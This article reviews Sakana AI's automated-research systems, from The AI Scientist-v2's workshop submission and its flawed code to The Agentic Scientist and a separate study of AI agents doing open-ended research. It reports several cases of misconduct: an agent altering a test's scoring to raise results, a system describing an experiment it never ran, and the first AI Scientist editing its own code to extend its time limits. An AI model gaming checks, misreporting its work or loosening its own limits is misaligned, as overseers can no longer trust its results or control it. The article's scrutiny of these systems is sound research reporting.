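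The paper never received a final decision. The team and the organisers had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, because researchers had not yet settled whether to publish AI-generated work. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, where they could in theory have rejected the paper, as Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledged. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. Yamada and colleagues called the paper "accepted" in places, which is a slight overstatement.

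### The paper that scored well

The successful paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned 3 + 4 and 7 × 2, for example, should also be able to work out 3 × 4. The AI Scientist-v2 tried to encourage this in an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. Its idea was to penalise large changes in the hidden state from one symbol to the next:

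total loss = prediction loss + λ · average squared change in the hidden state

This has the same form as the training objective for Yamada's stochastic gates, with λ again setting the strength of the penalty.

The system trained networks on 1,000 short arithmetic expressions and tested them on 200. Without the penalty, accuracy reached about 84%. Stronger penalties reduced the changes they targeted, but they didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The paper presented this as a negative result, and the reviewers liked its clear account of the failure. They also wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked, and tests on other types of network and more realistic tasks.

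When the team read the code, they found that it didn't match the paper. The code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM combines them, so the experiment never tested a penalty on the hidden state. One reviewer had praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state.

The test data had an even bigger problem. The paper described the 200 test expressions as unseen during training, but the code drew the training and test sets at random from the same small pool. Yamada and colleagues recreated the data ten times and reported that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

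The real overlap was probably much higher. The published code uses the digits 1 to 9 and two operators, which allows only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 expressions. A thousand random draws should include more than 99% of them, so almost every test question would also have appeared in training. The figure of 57% may come from counting repeated questions only once, since a test set of 200 random draws would contain about 115 different expressions, or about 57% of 200. Either way, the experiment provides very little evidence about how networks handle new combinations.

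The paper had smaller errors too. It claimed that adding an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, made little difference. But its graph showed the network with attention reaching 100% accuracy, well above the network without it. When the team repeated the comparison with numbers from 10 to 19, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and 0% without it, which suggests that the original task was too easy. The paper also cited a 2016 textbook for the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997.

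In their own review, the team gave the paper 5 out of 10 by workshop standards, a borderline acceptance, and 4 by main-conference standards. They judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

The rejected papers had worse faults. The one on label noise (wrong labels in training data) reported that a correction method called temperature scaling had helped only a little, but the system had written code for this method and never used it. The team thought the paper probably described the experiment as if it had happened because the writing stage had access to the plans and code.

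The pest paper described training on several datasets together, but the system had trained a separate model on each one. It had written a correct version of the combined training, but that code failed to run, and the search selected a version that ran without errors but didn't combine the datasets. Yamada and colleagues thought the system would probably have chosen the correct version if it had worked. The search can easily detect code that crashes, but detecting code that tests the wrong idea is much harder.

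### How much did the test prove?

The most obvious objection is that people chose the ideas and the manuscripts. Yamada and colleagues compared this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. Lu and colleagues added that without filtering, the system would have produced the same papers, but among many others and at greater total cost.

These replies address the complaint that people secretly did the writing, but not how often the system produces a paper of this standard, which the team said they weren't trying to measure. Each submission was the best of several attempts, so one success in three submissions is not the system's success rate. Choosing the best attempts also required scientific judgement. According to Lu and colleagues, one criterion was whether the code correctly carried out the idea, which a system working alone would have to check for itself. Even with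 this check, the team submitted a paper whose description didn't match its code.

A second objection is that the standard was low. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main ICLR conference that year. The team agreed that this limits the result, and said the system couldn't yet consistently reach even workshop standard.

The workshop's theme may also have helped. Sakana AI replied that it had chosen the workshop for its broad range of topics, and that science benefits when researchers publish negative results. That is a good reason to publish them, but negative results are unusually easy to produce by mistake. A bug in a program will often stop a new method from beating the old one, which looks just like a real negative result. If the workshop had been for papers on improvements, such a bug would usually have left the system with nothing to report.

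Reviewers also have trouble detecting such mistakes from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues built an automated checker to look for flaws in AI-generated research. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the system's code and its record of the work.

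## What followed, and what has Yamada said about automated research?

In spring 2025, Yamada gave a talk on The AI Scientist-v2 at the ICBINB workshop, which had reviewed its papers. He doesn't appear to have published an interview or essay on automated research, so the talk's abstract is the closest thing to a personal statement from him on the subject. But it uses "we", so its opinions are probably the team's as well.

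Yamada presented the workshop result as a sign of AI's potential in science, but also named two problems. Checking the system's output takes a lot of time, which Yamada knew first-hand from helping to check the code behind the submitted papers. The system also had trouble forming new, high-impact hypotheses and justifying its design decisions "with deep domain expertise". The abstract ends with a call for shared norms and openness about AI-generated papers, because large numbers of them could damage peer review.

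### Positions signed with co-authors

Yamada's other statements come from papers with several authors. One is the March 2026 *Nature* article, for which he was a corresponding author with David Ha and Jeff Clune. In it, Lu and colleagues warned that automated paper-writing could overwhelm reviewers, inflate researchers' credentials, reuse other people's ideas without credit and eliminate scientists' jobs.

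The later paper *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for research with coding agents. Yamada was again a shared first author. The paper more specifically recommends that researchers disclose what agents contributed, watermark generated papers, and remain accountable for safety, authorship and the final claims.

Lu and colleagues were optimistic but careful about the future of such systems. They argued that once something begins to work in machine learning, even with clear flaws, it often improves within a few years and can exceed human performance. But they added that some weaknesses, such as confidently stating falsehoods, have been surprisingly hard to fix and might persist, and they thought it unclear whether AI could make great conceptual leaps. Sakana AI put the point about improvement more strongly in its announcement of the article,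 writing that a new capability "becomes superhuman surprisingly soon" once it starts to work. Yamada signed the article but not the announcement, so the more careful version is the one to attribute to him.

Both papers discuss safety only briefly. The main text of the *Nature* article lists "unethical or dangerous experiments" among its concerns and has one sentence calling for more research to keep exploratory AI safe and aligned with human values. Lange and colleagues added the precaution of running the agents' code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect other systems. They had reason to worry, because the first version of The AI Scientist had edited its own program to extend its time limits.

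Yamada does not appear to have published a personal view on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his former employer, Sakana AI, lists The AI Scientist among its projects on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. This is the company's description and may not reflect Yamada's own view.

### Scores from an automated judge

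Human reviewers can't read hundreds of AI-generated papers, so the *Nature* article presents the Automated Reviewer, a system built to score them. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five separate reviews of a manuscript, following the NeurIPS conference's guidelines, and then to combine them into a decision as a senior reviewer would.

Lu and colleagues tested it on papers whose fate at ICLR was already known. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of two percentages: the share of accepted papers that the judge also accepts, and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing at random gives about 50%. For comparison they used an experiment from 2021, in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The article reports error rates, which convert to these figures:

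| Judge | Accepted papers also accepted | Rejected papers also rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because o4-mini's training data could have included the earlier papers and the decisions on them. The drop from 69% to 66% is within the margin of error, so any such advantage was probably small.

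On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer had the same balanced accuracy as the human committee but made the opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. This may be partly because a conference can accept only a limited number of papers and the Automated Reviewer has no such limit. But leniency is the more serious fault in a test of an AI scientist, where the main worry is that weak papers will be accepted. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

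The team then used the Automated Reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist. Papers written with newer language models scored higher. Sakana AI called this trend "a clear scaling law", a strong term given that the model's release date explained only about half of the variation in scores. Each data point was an average of only three or six papers. Scores also rose as the tree search grew to 30 nodes, though they stayed at roughly 3 to 4 out of 10.

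These scores are weaker evidence than human reviews for two reasons. First, the team validated the Automated Reviewer on papers written by people, and AI-generated papers can fail in different ways. A person who describes an experiment has usually done it, but The AI Scientist-v2 wrote up a correction method it had never run. The Automated Reviewer reads only the manuscript, so it would have trouble detecting this. Second, newer models write better, so a higher score could reflect better prose rather than better research.

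Human reviewers have some of the same problems, and they also missed the errors in the successful workshop paper. But the Automated Reviewer only estimates what human reviewers would decide, which adds another source of error. Lange and colleagues later used it and warned that its scores are a proxy that a system could learn to exploit, like any other measure.

### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana AI released The Agentic Scientist in October 2026, in a code repository named AI-Scientist-v3. Yamada is listed third on the paper but shared first authorship with Robert Tjarko Lange and Luca Grillotti. According to the contribution statement, he helped start the project, contributed core ideas and led the work on its one conference submission.

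The same statement is the latest source on Yamada's employment. According to it, he did the work "while he was at Sakana AI", so he had probably left by October 2026, although the title page lists him under Sakana AI. The paper doesn't name a new employer.

The system coordinates coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a language model edits files and runs programs by itself. Lange and colleagues thought that earlier automated researchers had too narrow a range of ideas and too often made small changes to whatever was already scoring well. The new system works in four steps:

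1. **Setting the task.** Researchers supply a starting program and another program that scores any attempt to improve it. They can also describe the project in words and have an agent draft both.
2. **Investigation.** Several workers run in parallel. In each cycle, one agent reads the earlier results and writes down a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, which is a checklist that the experiment must satisfy. This agent can't run experiments. A second agent writes the code, tests it and checks it against the rubric. The workers then share what they have learned.
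3. **Gathering evidence.** Agents run ablations on the best program, changing one part at a time, and can repeat them with different random seeds.
4. **Writing.** An agent drafts the paper along with a map that links each claim to its source. Another agent compares the draft with the data and sends back any claims that go too far.

The AI Scientist-v2 had no rubrics. A rubric that required combined training could have caught the mismatch between the system's pest paper and the code. The map of claims should also make it harder to report an experiment that was never run.

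A rubric covers only the problems its writers anticipated. In one test, agents had to improve the training of a small language model on mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one of the models used to run the agents, the agent also changed the scoring. The original test allowed one attempt per question, but the agent let the small model answer several times and took the most common answer. This raised the score without improving the training. The instructions hadn't explicitly required the agent to keep the test fixed, and none of the automatic checks flagged the change. The team found it only by auditing the code by hand.

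### A conference paper made with the system

The team used a development version of The Agentic Scientist to help produce one paper for ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) studied a way of training neural networks that is closer to biology than the usual method.

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates the gradient by sending the error backwards through the same weights that produced the answer. Brains have no known way to do this. Real neurons also tend to follow Dale's principle, meaning each one either excites or inhibits all the neurons it connects to. Error Diffusion, which Isamu Kaneko published on a web page around 2000, works within both limits by sending the output error directly to every layer and keeping excitatory and inhibitory signals in separate streams.

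Kaneko's method was for yes-or-no questions, which have a single output error. A network that recognises the ten digits has ten errors, and each hidden unit needs to know which one to learn from. The Agentic Scientist came up with a simple rule:

error used by hidden unit i = error of output (i mod C)

Here C is the number of outputs, and "i mod C" is the remainder after dividing i by C. With ten digits, hidden units 3, 13 and 23 all learn from the error for the digit 3.

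The system also found three adjustments that made training more stable. With them, the network classified 96.7% of handwritten digits correctly, up from 50.4%, and 61.7% of small colour photographs, up from 11.6%. Direct Feedback Alignment, which also avoids backpropagation but does not follow Dale's principle, reached 97.6% and 69.1%.

The adjustments ranked differently in importance on the two tasks. One made the units respond more gradually to their input, which stops the learning signal from fading. Removing it lowered accuracy by 71 percentage points on digits and 15 on photographs. Another corrected for an imbalance in the errors, which arises because each picture belongs to only one of ten classes, so most of the signals push the outputs down. Removing that correction lowered accuracy by 48 points on photographs but only 0.3 on digits, so it would have seemed almost useless to a researcher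 who tested only digits.

People made most of the scientific decisions. They chose Error Diffusion as the subject, picked the benchmarks and wrote the first rubrics, one of which banned any hidden use of backpropagation. They also moved the method to simulated robots and a video game, where the system adapted it further.

Before submission, the researchers checked the code, figures and references. They removed citations that didn't support the text, added statistical tests, and changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" backpropagation to say that the two were on par. These edits added words equal to 17.5% of the generated draft and deleted 10.7% of it. After peer review, they added words equal to 32.8% of the submitted version and deleted 15.6% of it.

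The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk. The conference set a higher bar than the ICBINB workshop, but as Lange and colleagues said, the acceptance is evidence about researchers working with the system, not about the system alone.

Even the revised paper gives the method's score on the video game inconsistently, as 20.9 in one place and 23.0 in another. The second figure seems to belong to a variant that ignores Dale's principle. Direct Feedback Alignment scored 19.8, so if 20.9 is correct, the two methods performed about equally well.

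### What happens without people in charge?

Lange and colleagues also ran the system by itself. In their most impressive example, it started from the text and code of a published method for teaching a language model the contents of a long document. The method splits the document into chunks and turns each one into a small change to the model's weights, but combining the changes can mix up facts from different chunks. The Agentic Scientist used the user's question to choose which chunk's change to apply. This and two smaller fixes raised accuracy to 98%, while approaches that ignored the question reached at most about 52%. The test used artificial documents with numbers hidden in them, so the fix may not work as well on real ones.

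The team ran 70 more projects on five tasks, using 14 combinations of language model and coding tool. Papers produced with newer models tended to get higher scores from the Automated Reviewer, but no outside reviewers assessed them.

A separate group ran a stricter test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

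Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers'. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

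The agents could ask another AI agent to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded to its reviews by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and neither spent even half of its language model budget.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the failures. OpenAI has since released the stronger GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

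Kirgis and colleagues designed this test partly because they distrust blind peer review, including the workshop test of The AI Scientist-v2. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only the successes. The second criticism applies less to Yamada's team, which reported all three submissions and used no other venue, though it chose those three from a larger set of manuscripts.

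The failures don't contradict the results for The Agentic Scientist, because the tasks were different. The Agentic Scientist needs a program that scores each attempt, and the score always shows whether a change has helped. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they did worst at this. In the ALIFE project, Yamada and the other researchers made many of those decisions. The weakness resembles one Yamada described in 2025, when he said The AI Scientist-v2 struggled to justify its design choices.
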